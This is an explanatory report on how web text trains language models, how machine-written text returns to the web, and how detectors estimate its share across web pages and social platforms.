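# How AI systems trained on web text affect the web, public discussion and later AI systems

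## How web text becomes a language model and returns to the web

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Much of the text these models learn from comes from the public web, such as encyclopedia articles, news, shop pages, blogs and forum threads. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, text written by language models has also been added to the web in much larger amounts than before. People post what chatbots write for them, companies fill websites with it, and automated accounts publish it without anyone reading it first. Developers then collect web text again to train their next model, and what they collect now includes text written by earlier models.

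### From web page to training set

Collection begins with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to download more. The best-known public archive of these pages comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected them since 2008 and releases a new crawl for free about once a month. The archive is a sample of the web, because Common Crawl's crawler prioritizes addresses that are few links away from the web's well-connected core. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it also generally keeps a random selection of a site's pages rather than all of them, so the archive may never include a given post on an obscure forum. Site owners can also turn crawlers away with a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers should not visit.

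Large developers train on more than Common Crawl. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl alongside pages from Anthropic's own crawler (up to July 2026), licensed collections, chats from users who allow it, printed texts, and text from other language models. It gives no proportions and few details about filtering. The Olmo 3 family of models is a better guide to filtering because its makers, led by the Allen Institute for AI, released the training data and code along with the models.

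In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) extracted the text from Common Crawl pages dating up to the end of 2024. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages not in English. Next they deduplicated the text, removing exact copies, then near-copies (keeping the most recent one), then long passages that recur across pages. Finally, they used two classifiers, small programs that learn from examples to sort text, to label each remaining page by topic and score its quality. They left the lowest-scoring pages out of the training mix and included the highest-scoring ones up to seven times.

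None of these steps tests whether a person wrote the page. Deduplication catches copies, but a chatbot's thorough rewording of a page shares few exact phrases with the original, so both can remain in the dataset. Ettinger and colleagues trained the classifier that scores quality on examples of good text, including chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Such a classifier could well score a chatbot's prose above a hurried human post, though this is an inference from the choice of examples, not a finding.

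Recent web text reaches new models. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a mid-sized model, describes much the same sequence of extraction, rule-based filtering and deduplication for English and Chinese pages that Common Crawl collected up to October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared.

### From training set to assistant

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability. After trillions of these predictions, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text in the same form, such as a half-written recipe or a forum argument. The model does not store a collection of the pages it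 was trained on. A single page usually has only a slight effect on the parameters, but the model can reproduce a passage word for word if it appeared often enough in the training text.

Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage, midtraining, on selected material. Much of it was synthetic data, which usually means machine-written text in a training set, whether someone made it on purpose or a crawler collected it unnoticed. For one portion, Ettinger and colleagues used an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to turn Reddit threads on academic subjects into multiple-choice questions. A human forum post can therefore reach a new model as machine-written text that never appeared on the web.

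Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3's makers first trained it to imitate example conversations. They then used pairs of answers, one better and one worse, to teach it to favour the better kind, and then gave it tasks and scored its results. Human judgement can directly influence post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions paid workers who help improve the company's models by, among other things, choosing between options.

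Tuning a language model to follow instructions can change its style, so it may not write like the average of the web text it learned from. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about the first 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the output with what the human author had written next. The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 stayed fairly close to human grammar and vocabulary. The versions Meta had tuned to follow instructions differed more, with sentences full of abstract nouns and trailing "-ing" clauses, and words like "palpable" and "camaraderie" in genres where people hardly ever use them. Because they could compare the tuned models with their own base versions, Reinhart and colleagues attributed the difference to the tuning and not simply to the web text. The output of OpenAI's GPT-4o had the same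 features, but they could not run the same check without access to its base version.

It is less clear why tuning has this effect. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) suspected that the human ratings were responsible. They first identified words, such as "nuanced" and "underscore", that a tuned Llama model used far more than its base version when it continued medical abstracts. They then showed paid participants pairs of abstracts on the same topic and of about the same length, one of which contained more of those words. Most participants were in Africa, because companies often recruit raters in the Global South. Participants preferred the abstracts with more of those words by a small but statistically significant margin. However, Juzek and Ward had chosen the pairs for their strong contrast and had to exclude nearly half the participants, mostly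 for failing attention checks. Ratings look like one cause of the style, but it is unclear how much of it they explain.

Newer models may also have picked up the style from older models' text, in which case the circuit itself would be a cause. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model that came close to human style, was trained with neither instruction tuning nor synthetic data from earlier models. But the closest match overall was a base version of Llama 3.1, a much later model, which suggests that post-training is the more likely cause.

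Describing a single assistant style is a simplification, because models differ in how they write. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews imitating particular people, but the reviews still formed a separate cluster for each model.

### How the output gets back onto the web

The most ordinary way for model text to reach the web is for a person to ask a chatbot for a draft and post it. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, found signs of this in peer reviews, scientific papers, consumer complaints, job postings and the press releases of companies and the United Nations. Other people write first and ask a chatbot to tidy up. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that even minimal edits added adjectives, cut pronouns and moved essays from first-person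 argument towards an impersonal, academic style. A text can therefore carry the assistant style even if a person supplied every idea in it, so the term "machine-written text" has to cover text that a model substantially rewrote as well as text it generated.

Model-written text also reaches the web in ways that involve people less. Owners of automated sites use software to produce pages on whatever the public searches for, and earn money from the advertising. Marketing accounts recommend products in forum threads, using comments that a model drafted and an employee may or may not have read. On bot accounts, software both produces and publishes the posts, without a person approving each one. Platforms also build models into their own pages. On X, for instance, users have been able to call the chatbot Grok into a thread, where its reply appears as a public post.

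These routes differ in how much human selection they involve. Someone who pastes an answer has at least looked at it and decided it was worth posting, and may have discarded worse ones first, while a bot posts text that no one has reviewed.

### The circuit and its shortcut

Put together, the stages form a loop:

1. A model produces text in response to a request.
2. A person, a company or a bot publishes that text as a page, post or comment.
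3. Readers come across it and believe it, skim it, or argue with it.
4. Some of them later write something of their own, perhaps with its facts, its phrases or its opinions.
5. Crawlers collect the machine-written text and the new human writing together, and developers filter both into a training set.
6. The next model learns from that set and begins to answer requests in its turn.

Machine-written text can pass directly from stage 2 to stage 5 without anyone reading it. It can also get there indirectly, when people who have absorbed some of it write their own posts.

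Retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up web pages while it answers, is the shortcut from stage 2 back to stage 1, and it requires no new training. Developers run separate crawlers for training and retrieval. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather training text and OAI-SearchBot for search, and a site owner can admit one and block the other. Anthropic has three bots, for model development, for searching the web and for fetching pages at a user's direction. Correcting a web page can remove a false statement from answers that rely on retrieval, but a false statement that a model absorbed in training stays in its parameters until further training changes them.

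Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, turned a version of the loop into equations. They picture the web's shared knowledge as an archive, for example Wikipedia, that people and models both write and both learn from. In slightly simplified notation, the archive grows at the rate

dK/dt = aH + bQg − cK

where K is the size of the archive, H is the skill of the human contributors, Q is the volume of questions that people put to models, and a, b and c are constants. The factor g is a gate: the share of model output that editors and moderators let in, which rises with the accuracy of the answers. The last term stands for material that disappears or goes out of date. Further equations tie the parts together. New material pulls the archive's average quality towards its own level, and pulls more weakly the larger the archive is. A model's accuracy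 depends on its own skill and on the archive's quality. People learn from the archive and from models' answers, and the more they know, the fewer questions they ask.

A batch of poor answers can then lower the quality of both the next model's training data and the material people study before they contribute. Depending on the constants, the equations can produce healthy growth or model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose accuracy or variety. The gate is probably the weakest assumption. It admits answers according to their accuracy, as if moderators could always judge it, so a fluent wrong answer has no advantage over a clumsy one. Quality is also a single number, so the equations cannot represent a web that stays accurate while its style or range of opinion narrows.

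### One answer, followed all the way round

In this invented example, a retired plumber called Marta answers a question on a home-repair forum in 2021 about why a toilet hisses at night. She explains that mains pressure rises when the neighbours stop using water, and a worn inlet valve lets a little through. She suggests trying a new washer before buying a whole new valve, and adds that limescale causes the same problem in her town. A crawler collects the thread, the filters keep it, and it becomes part of a model's pretraining data along with many other pages about plumbing.

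Years later Dan asks a chatbot the same question. The answer explains night-time pressure correctly but omits the limescale and the washer. It also says it is crucial to replace the valve within a week, which no plumber ever said. Dan pastes the answer under a stranger's question on another forum. The next day a different chatbot, looking up pages for somebody else, finds Dan's post and repeats the one-week rule without having been trained on it.

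Priya also reads Dan's post. She replaces her valve, the hissing stops, and a month later she tells a neighbourhood group that a hissing valve must be replaced within a week. She types this herself, so her post is human writing by any definition. The next crawl collects Marta's answer, Dan's post and Priya's, which share too little wording for deduplication to match them. The new training set now has one source for the washer and two for the one-week rule, and those two look independent even though Priya got the rule from Dan's post.

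### Three questions that need separate answers

Dan's post shows how different three often-confused questions about this cycle are: whether machine-written text is common, whether it influences people, and whether it changes later models.

The share of text that is machine-written depends on what is counted. An automated site may add a huge number of pages that nobody opens, which raises the machine-written share of web pages but barely changes the share of what people read. The share in a training set differs again, because developers filter out some pages and repeat others.

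Measuring influence requires comparing what people wrote with what they would have written otherwise. Priya may have recommended a new valve anyway. Or she may have got the one-week rule from a private chat with a model, in which case the model influenced her but the published post did not. The amount of machine-written text on the web therefore doesn't show how much influence models have, because chatbots could change how people write even if such text were rare, and it could be everywhere without changing anyone's mind.

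Whether machine-written pages change later models depends on which pages survive filtering, how much other text contradicts them, and what post-training does afterwards. Many such pages might have little effect if developers discard them, while a few might have a large effect if they score well in filtering and are repeated seven times in the training data. If a new assistant writes like its predecessor, the web is only one possible explanation. Its developers may also have trained it on synthetic data they generated, or hired raters who prefer the same words, such as "nuanced".

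## How much of the web is written by machines

Estimates published in 2026 put the machine-written share of the web between 10% and 50%. The studies mostly sample the same archive, Common Crawl, and use some of the same detectors, which are programs that estimate from wording alone whether a text is machine-written. The estimates differ mainly because the studies count different pages, but also because only some researchers correct for the detectors' mistakes.

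### Two kinds of detector

To build a trained classifier, developers collect texts labelled as human-written or machine-written, often on the same subjects, and adjust a language model until it can tell them apart. Open Pangram, a free classifier from the detection company Pangram, is the main classifier used in the two largest page counts below. Its training examples included human texts that a chatbot had edited, so it can also detect partial machine involvement.

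The other kind of detector needs no labelled examples. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words and people choose unlikely ones more often. Predictability alone can mislead, since a text on an odd subject is hard to predict whoever wrote it. Binoculars, a widely used detector of this kind, therefore uses two related language models. It divides a measure of how unlikely the text is under one model by a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions for the same passage are under the other. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

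Classifiers trained to detect AI text can react to features unrelated to authorship. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on web pages from before 2022, when hardly any web text came from language models. Although set to flag 1% of the human texts in a test collection, it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Classifiers also do worse on text unlike their training examples. Open Pangram seemed to catch about 90% of fully generated English text, but the figure fell to about 73% when Visokay and colleagues removed test texts that resembled its training data. In other languages it caught 36%.

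Tests of predictability can mistake human text that language models have memorised for machine writing. The system in *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), which is built on Binoculars, wrongly flagged a site hosting the Bible. Such tests also miss less predictable machine-written text, which newer models often produce. In mid-2025 the system detected nearly all the sites the researchers had generated with Wix, a commercial website builder. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, the system detected none of 67 new sites. It also missed every test site written with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

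Commercial detectors make far fewer mistakes. Pangram's paid detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages as AI-written when Visokay and colleagues tried it, and it classified all 1,320 pages correctly in a test by He and Govindan. But He and Govindan estimated that using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. So the largest studies use free detectors and have to account for their errors.

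### Correcting a count for a detector's errors

Researchers who know how often a detector errs can correct their totals even though they can't tell which individual verdicts are wrong. Let p be the prevalence, the true share of pages that are machine-written. The detector flags a share s of those pages (its sensitivity) and a share f of the human ones (its false positive rate). The share of all pages it flags, q, is then

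q = ps + (1 − p)f

Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = p(s − f), and so

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

That is, true prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate). Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction.

A detector might correctly flag 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly flag 2% of human-written ones. If it flags 12% of all pages, the true share of machine-written pages is (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 11.4%, which is close to the raw count. If it flags 3%, the true share is 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%, and people wrote roughly two-thirds of the flagged pages.

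When machine-written text is rare, the estimate of its share depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate were really 3%, the second collection might contain no machine-written text, while the estimate for the first would fall only to 10.3%. Sensitivity matters more when machine-written text is common. With a sensitivity of 0.70, a flagged share of 12% would give an estimate of 14.7%.

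Researchers also have to measure a detector's error rates on the kind of page they are studying. Someone who accepted Open Pangram's 1% false positive rate and assumed a sensitivity of 0.90 would conclude that about 4% of English pages from before ChatGPT were machine-written.

### About a quarter of pages in August 2026

Visokay and colleagues designed their study with these errors in mind. They used all 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026 and analysed 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains. A simple random sample would have contained very few pages from the best-connected sites, so they ranked domains by PageRank and divided the ranking into six tiers. A domain's PageRank depends on how many other domains link to it and how important those domains are. From each snapshot they drew 20,000 domains, including all of the roughly 900 in the top tier, and picked random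 pages within each domain. They then weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its share of the snapshot.

The researchers counted a page as machine-written if a language model had generated or revised its text. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of what Common Crawl had captured.

Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored those containing English. The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimated prevalence and error rates together, instead of applying the correction once to the total. They estimated false positive rates from the 30 snapshots from before 2022, separately by language, text length, type of domain and PageRank tier. They estimated sensitivity from collections of known machine-written text.

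The result for August 2026 was 23.6% of pages, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. Prevalence had risen by 0.2 percentage points a year up to February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. It also varied a great deal from one part of the web to another:

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated machine-written share |
|---|---|
| Most central domains (top 0.001%) | 11.6% |
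| Least central domains (bottom 90%) | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Over 300 words | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The top tier includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The lowest tiers include many sites like those of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. The two lowest tiers hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth since December 2021. Prevalence rose by 24 percentage points in those two tiers and by 16 in the rest.

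Differences in the languages, lengths and tiers of pages explain little of the gap between .com and .gov. Giving every type of domain the same mix lowers .com to 26.4% and raises .gov to 7.5%.

The figure for pages without English is much less certain. Only Open Pangram scored them, and more than half are in languages for which the researchers had no test texts. The estimated machine-written share ranges from about 13% to 18%, depending on the assumptions. The share for English pages is well above that in each case, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

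The overall figure is also less certain than its narrow interval suggests. In the latest snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. The fitted model treated Binoculars as close to useless on web pages, so the estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. Binoculars may be missing machine-written pages because of the weakness that He and Govindan found, since much recent text presumably comes from models it can't recognise. Open Pangram may also be raising more false alarms now than it did on the old pages.

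The main model allows Open Pangram's error rates to change only once, after 2021. Versions of the model that shared this assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2% of pages. In a small pilot, the researchers let the false positive rate drift from one snapshot to the next, and the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%. The researchers could not tell from the data which approach was right. About a quarter of pages is the best available estimate, but someone who thinks the detector has been getting worse could defend a considerably lower number.

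### Existing pages and new pages

For the Pew Research Center report *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. The AI-text detector Open Pangram found significant signs of machine writing or editing on 10% of the pages from July 2026. Among those published since ChatGPT's launch, the share was 35%.

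The 10% figure covers all the pages that exist at one moment, many of them written long before ChatGPT, while the 35% figure is closer to the share of new pages. If an archive of 1,000 human-written pages gains 100 pages a year, half of them machine-written, the machine-written share of new pages is 50% from the start. But the share of the whole archive is only 4.5% after one year, 8.3% after two and 16.7% after five. A headline about "new pages" and one about "the web" can therefore give very different numbers and both be correct.

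The 35% pools almost four years of pages, including some from early 2023, when few people used chatbots, so it isn't a pure measure of flow. It also covers only pages that state a publication date in their code. Pew Research Center found such dates on 10 to 15% of pages and warns that those pages are not a random subset. Using a different method, Dolezal and colleagues also found 35% for newly published websites in the Internet Archive.

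Pew's 10% is harder to reconcile with the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages a month later. Both teams used Open Pangram, but they treated short pages differently, which explains part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the detector would have flagged roughly 13 to 19% of English pages if they had left no pages out. They present that range as agreeing with Pew's figure, but even its lower end is above 10%.

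The missing correction can't explain much of the remaining difference. Pew Research Center reports that Open Pangram flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Even if the detector missed three in ten machine-written pages, the correction would only raise the estimate from 10% to 13%. A more likely reason is that Pew's team set the detector more strictly. They chose a threshold that matched the classifications of Pangram's paid model. The other study's setting produced several times as many false alarms on older English-language pages. A strict setting probably misses many pages that a chatbot only edited.

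Pew also checked 62,370 pages with the paid model, which agreed with the free one on 96% of them. Frequent agreement is expected by chance, because both detectors label most pages human-written. Both also showed the same upward trend, and some of their largest disagreements were in the oldest snapshots. This counts against the idea that an increase in false positives produced the rise, although one company made both detectors.

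### Why new articles can level off while the total keeps rising

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, sorted 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl by publication date. The share that was mostly machine-written reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two. It then leveled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

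These figures are averages from three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. Each flagged less than 2% of the articles from before ChatGPT. On articles that Graphite generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none missed more than 5% from any one model, but nobody had edited those articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* cautions that many articles now mix human and machine writing. The detectors seldom reported a mixture (Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9% of articles, and GPTZero labelled 6.4% as mixed), but this may be because they fail to detect it rather than because it is rare.

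At first sight, a year of no growth conflicts with the acceleration that Visokay and colleagues found over the same period. The obvious reply is that one study measured the flow and the other the stock. It is only half an answer, as a little arithmetic shows. If S is the machine-written share of the stock, F the share of the flow, and r the yearly number of new pages relative to the stock, and if old pages disappear at random, then

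dS/dt = r(F − S)

The machine-written share of all text on the web (S) keeps rising as long as the machine-written share of new text (F) is higher. If F stays constant and new text is added at a constant rate relative to existing text (r), the rise should slow as S approaches F.

A rough comparison is possible for English-only pages. Their machine-written share rose from about 3% in February 2023 to 16% in January 2025 and 33% in August 2026, averaging around 9% in the first period and 24% in the second. Graphite's figure for the machine-written share of new articles probably averaged about 35% in the first period and was 50% in the second. The gap F − S was therefore about 26 points in both periods, so the machine-written share of English-only pages should have grown at a constant rate, but it grew by 6.7 points a year in the first period and 10.8 in the second.

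Something else must have changed, or one of the measurements is wrong. New pages may be arriving faster now that they cost so little to produce. Growth may also have moved to pages that Graphite doesn't count, since its sample contains only dated articles and list-style posts with a particular kind of markup. That would usually exclude a plumbing firm's service pages, for instance. Graphite also counts an article as machine-written only if most of it is, so an increase in lighter machine editing would raise the estimate for the stock but barely affect Graphite's.

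The acceleration could also be an error, if Open Pangram's false positive rate has been climbing. Pew's data come from the same detector, so they would share its faults. They also show an acceleration, with the flagged share of .com pages rising by about 1.9 percentage points a year between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, and by 3.9 points over the following year. Pew also counted typical chatbot habits on pages published since ChatGPT's launch, but the counts don't help show whether the acceleration is real. Em dashes roughly doubled between early 2024 and early 2026, while words such as "pivotal" and "tapestry" hardly became more common, perhaps because newer models use them less.

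Machine-written text can plateau among articles while growing faster across all pages, and the most likely reason seems to be a shift towards other kinds of page. Confirming this would require a study that tracks each kind of page separately over time.

### Sites that consist mostly of generated text

The researchers He and Govindan counted whole sites instead of pages. They looked for sites whose informational prose is mostly AI-generated, with little human input, so a site where people use a chatbot to polish their own drafts should not count.

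Judging a site from one page would wrongly flag too many sites. If 5% of sites were mostly generated and a detector caught all of them but had a false positive rate of 1%, about one in six of the sites it flagged would be false positives. The researchers therefore removed menus, footers and other repeated text from 15 pages per site, ran Binoculars on each page, and trained a small classifier on the spread of the 15 scores. In tests, the classifier mislabelled 0.12% of human-written sites and 0.61% of the polished ones.

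Using the Binoculars detector, He and Govindan examined 117,069 sites from Common Crawl and grouped them by the earliest date among each site's sampled pages. The share of sites with mostly machine-generated text was 2.0% for the second half of 2022, 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and 20.9% for early 2026. The recent dip is probably not a real decline, because Binoculars misses text from the newest models, and He and Govindan treat all their figures as lower bounds. The figures cover only sites with at least 15 pages of English prose, about 9% of those sampled, so they exclude the many small sites that have just a home page and a contact form.

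Some of these sites used to have human authors. Of 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's launch, 4,774 had moved clearly towards machine-like scores. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, an average of only 334 sites met the same test. One site about employee benefits kept its subject and its author's name, but its later posts were shorter and more formulaic.

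Money seems to be a common motive. About 80% of the mostly generated sites had a clear financial reason to attract visitors, compared with 60% of the others. The researchers traced 18 of the sites, on subjects such as recipes and home life, to a single advertising account. Each credited all its articles to one fictitious author, and together they had over 290,000 posts.

### Pages that exist and pages that people read

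These counts give every page or site equal weight, although web traffic is heavily concentrated on a small number of sites.

Links offer a rough hint of how much machine-written text people come across. Averaged over all the snapshots, the top tier in the study by Visokay and colleagues holds 4% of the pages but 30% of the total PageRank, which means that someone clicking links at random would spend 30% of their time there. Machine-written text is least common in that tier, so such a person would come across it on less than 24% of the pages they visited. Real readers don't click at random, though, and many arrive from a search engine.

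Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers articles that appeared in the first two pages of Google results in June 2025. A detector classed 14% of them, and 7% of those in first place, as machine-written. Correcting for the error rates that Graphite gives for the detector lowers these figures to about 10% and 3%. Graphite compares the 14% with the share among newly published articles, which was roughly half, and concludes that machine-written articles do badly in search. But Google's results also include articles from before ChatGPT, which would keep the share low even if Google treated new articles of both kinds alike. The lower share in first place is better evidence that machine-written articles do badly, though older articles may have an advantage there too.

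Bing's results look less favourable to human writing. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches, and 44% of them returned at least one mostly AI-generated site in the top ten results. Those sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12, compared with 11. Neither study recorded how many people clicked on the results.

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) points out that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl's crawler, and that people presumably write most of what those sites publish, so the archive may understate human writing. The crawler also can't reach pages behind a login or inside an app, which excludes much of social media. The 500-character minimum that Visokay and colleagues used removes most stand-alone comments and reviews. When a long forum thread qualifies, the detector gives a single result for all the people who wrote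 in it.

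## How much of forum and social media posting is written by machines

Counts of web pages mostly leave out social media, so researchers and companies have measured it separately. Their estimates of the machine-written share range from about 2% of Reddit comments to 81% of long LinkedIn posts. Some of this gap exists because people use chatbots far more on LinkedIn than on Reddit. But estimates for LinkedIn alone range from 30% to 81% within a few months of 2026, so much of the variation comes from differences in method.

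### Why posts are harder to measure than pages

Detectors are less accurate on short posts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector for social media that was right about 94% of the time on texts under 150 characters and more than 98% of the time on longer ones, so they left the short texts out of their count. Pangram, whose detectors were also used in the page counts, ignores texts of 50 words or fewer. These minimums make the results more reliable, but they exclude the one-line replies that make up much of the conversation on X or Reddit.

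Posts are also hard to get. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) took its human-written tweets from older collections because X had put researchers' access behind a paywall. Posts known to be machine-written are even scarcer. According to *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), few collections cover social media, and researchers generated most of that text themselves. One exception contains posts by real AI-run bots on Twitter, but its makers found the bots through messages that gave them away, so it probably represents careless operators best. Researchers also can't rely on authors to label their posts. Medium allowed AI-assisted articles if writers disclosed the help, and Sun and colleagues estimated that 0.81% of authors disclosed it.

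A bigger problem is that a model can learn to write like ordinary users. Dawkins and colleagues took 1,000 tweets on each of 11 contested topics, such as abortion and Brexit, and had GPT-4o describe each tweet's topic and stance. They asked four models to write tweets from those descriptions, both before and after fine-tuning the models (training them further) on up to 2,000 unrelated tweets. Fine-tuning a model took at most three hours and cost between 3 cents and $26.

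People wrote half the texts in each test, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPTZero's commercial detector was right 94.5% of the time when the other half were tweets from the standard GPT-4o, and 49.4% when they were from the version with the most fine-tuning. The standard model wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis, and fine-tuning almost eliminated both differences. Human judges were right 61% of the time with the standard model and 54% with the fine-tuned one.

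Dawkins and colleagues also trained a detector on the fine-tuned model's own output, and even that reached only 72%. Training on output from a closely related model, which is the best a defender could hope to do if a campaign kept its model private, gave worse results.

Programs called humanizers, which reword machine-written text to hide its origin, cause similar trouble for some detectors. The University of Chicago study *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that GPTZero missed about half or more of the machine-written passages in most genres after one humanizer had altered them, while Pangram still missed few. All the counts below therefore mainly capture ordinary chatbot use, and posts by people who try to avoid detection may well be counted as human-written.

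### Estimates for each platform

Most of the 2026 figures come from companies that sell detectors. Pangram and GPTZero both offer a browser extension that labels posts as a user scrolls, and their figures come from the posts these extensions scanned. Pangram's chief executive, Spero (2026), analysed 1,002,627 posts of more than 50 words in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*. The posts were scanned by users who had agreed to share their results. Cui (2026) analysed 43 million posts for GPTZero in *Scrolling through ghosts*, which users had scanned on nine platforms between February and October. The headline figure covers only five of those platforms from July to October, where the detector flagged over 18% of posts as AI and another 3% as mixed.

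Sun and colleagues' count is an earlier baseline from outside the industry. They ran their own detector, OSM-Det, on about 2.4 million Medium articles, Quora answers and Reddit comments dating from January 2022 to October 2024 (July 2024 for Reddit). The table combines their latest figures with Cui's and with Pangram's breakdown by length, which The Decoder published in *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

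| Platform | Pangram, April–June 2026, 50–250 words | Pangram, April–June 2026, over 250 words | GPTZero, July–October 2026 | OSM-Det, mid to late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% | – |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | – | 37% |
| Facebook | – | – | 25% | – |
| Quora | – | – | – | 20% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% | – |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | – | – |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% | 2% (comments) |
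| YouTube | – | – | about 5% | – |

The two extensions give roughly similar figures for LinkedIn, but a third detection company, Originality.ai, got a figure about twice as high. Its *LinkedIn AI Content Study* classed 81.2% of 5,000 public posts from July 2026 as "Likely AI". The posts covered nine topics and had at least 100 words each. Pangram's figure for posts of 100 words or more would presumably lie between its 30% and its 41%, so length can't explain the gap.

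The remaining explanations are differences in the detectors and in how posts were chosen. Originality.ai selected public posts by topic, whereas the extensions scanned whatever appeared in their users' feeds. "Likely AI" may include posts that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, which Pangram counts separately. Running all three detectors on the same posts would show which of these differences matters most.

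Originality.ai's figures also seem to show a steep rise in likely AI-generated posts on LinkedIn, from roughly half of long posts in late 2024 to 81%, according to AdNews' *More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (2026). Its 2025 figure was 53.7%, but PPC Land reports that this came from 99 influential profiles. If well-known people use chatbots less than others do, part of the rise to 81% comes from the change in sample.

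Reddit's figures are low in every count, but they depend on whether replies are included. Pangram's detector classed 11.6% of top-level posts as machine-written and 98.1% of replies as human-written. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit items, which brought the combined machine-written share down to 4.4%. Spero found that top-level posts were still about five times as likely to be machine-written as replies of similar length. On LinkedIn, posts were 1.35 times as likely to be machine-written as comments, but only because comments are shorter. Comments were slightly more likely to be machine-written than posts of the same length.

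On Reddit, Sun and colleagues looked only at comments, and much of the 2% they reported as machine-written may be false positives. Their detector, OSM-Det, flagged 2.45% of comments in July 2024, but it also flagged 1.70% of Reddit texts known to be human. If it caught 98% of machine-written comments, correcting for both error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula lowers the estimate to 0.8%. On Medium, where the detector flagged 37.0% of texts, the same correction lowers the estimate only to 36.6%.

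The two figures for Medium are too different in kind to show whether its share of machine-written articles has fallen since 2024. OSM-Det learned from articles that a chatbot had polished as well as from ones it had written, so it should flag both, while Pangram's percentages cover only fully generated text. For Quora, Sun and colleagues also give a figure of 39%, but that was a peak in August 2023, and by autumn 2024 the share had fallen to about 20%. They suggest that Quora's chatbot service, Poe, caused the surge and that users then lost interest, though many people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time in those months.

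Pangram's detector classed 23.9% of articles on X (a long format offered alongside ordinary posts) as fully AI-generated and another 22.9% as AI-assisted or mixed. By this measure, about a quarter of X articles are AI-written, or almost half if partly human text is included.

On almost every platform, longer posts are more likely to be machine-written. GPTZero's detector flagged 38% of posts between 1,000 and 2,000 characters, about twice its overall rate. People have little reason to ask a chatbot for a six-word reply, and chatbots tend to write at length. Detectors may also miss more of the short machine-written posts, but that probably isn't the main reason, because short posts on Substack are flagged at least as often as long ones.

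### How the choice of users affects the figures

404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* points out that the extensions only scan posts that somebody came across, which is an advantage of counting this way. However, Pangram counts each post once, and GPTZero's 43 million are also distinct posts, so a post seen by a thousand users counts the same as a post seen by one. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of what people read is AI-written. They don't measure the AI-written share of everything published either, because users never come across most of it.

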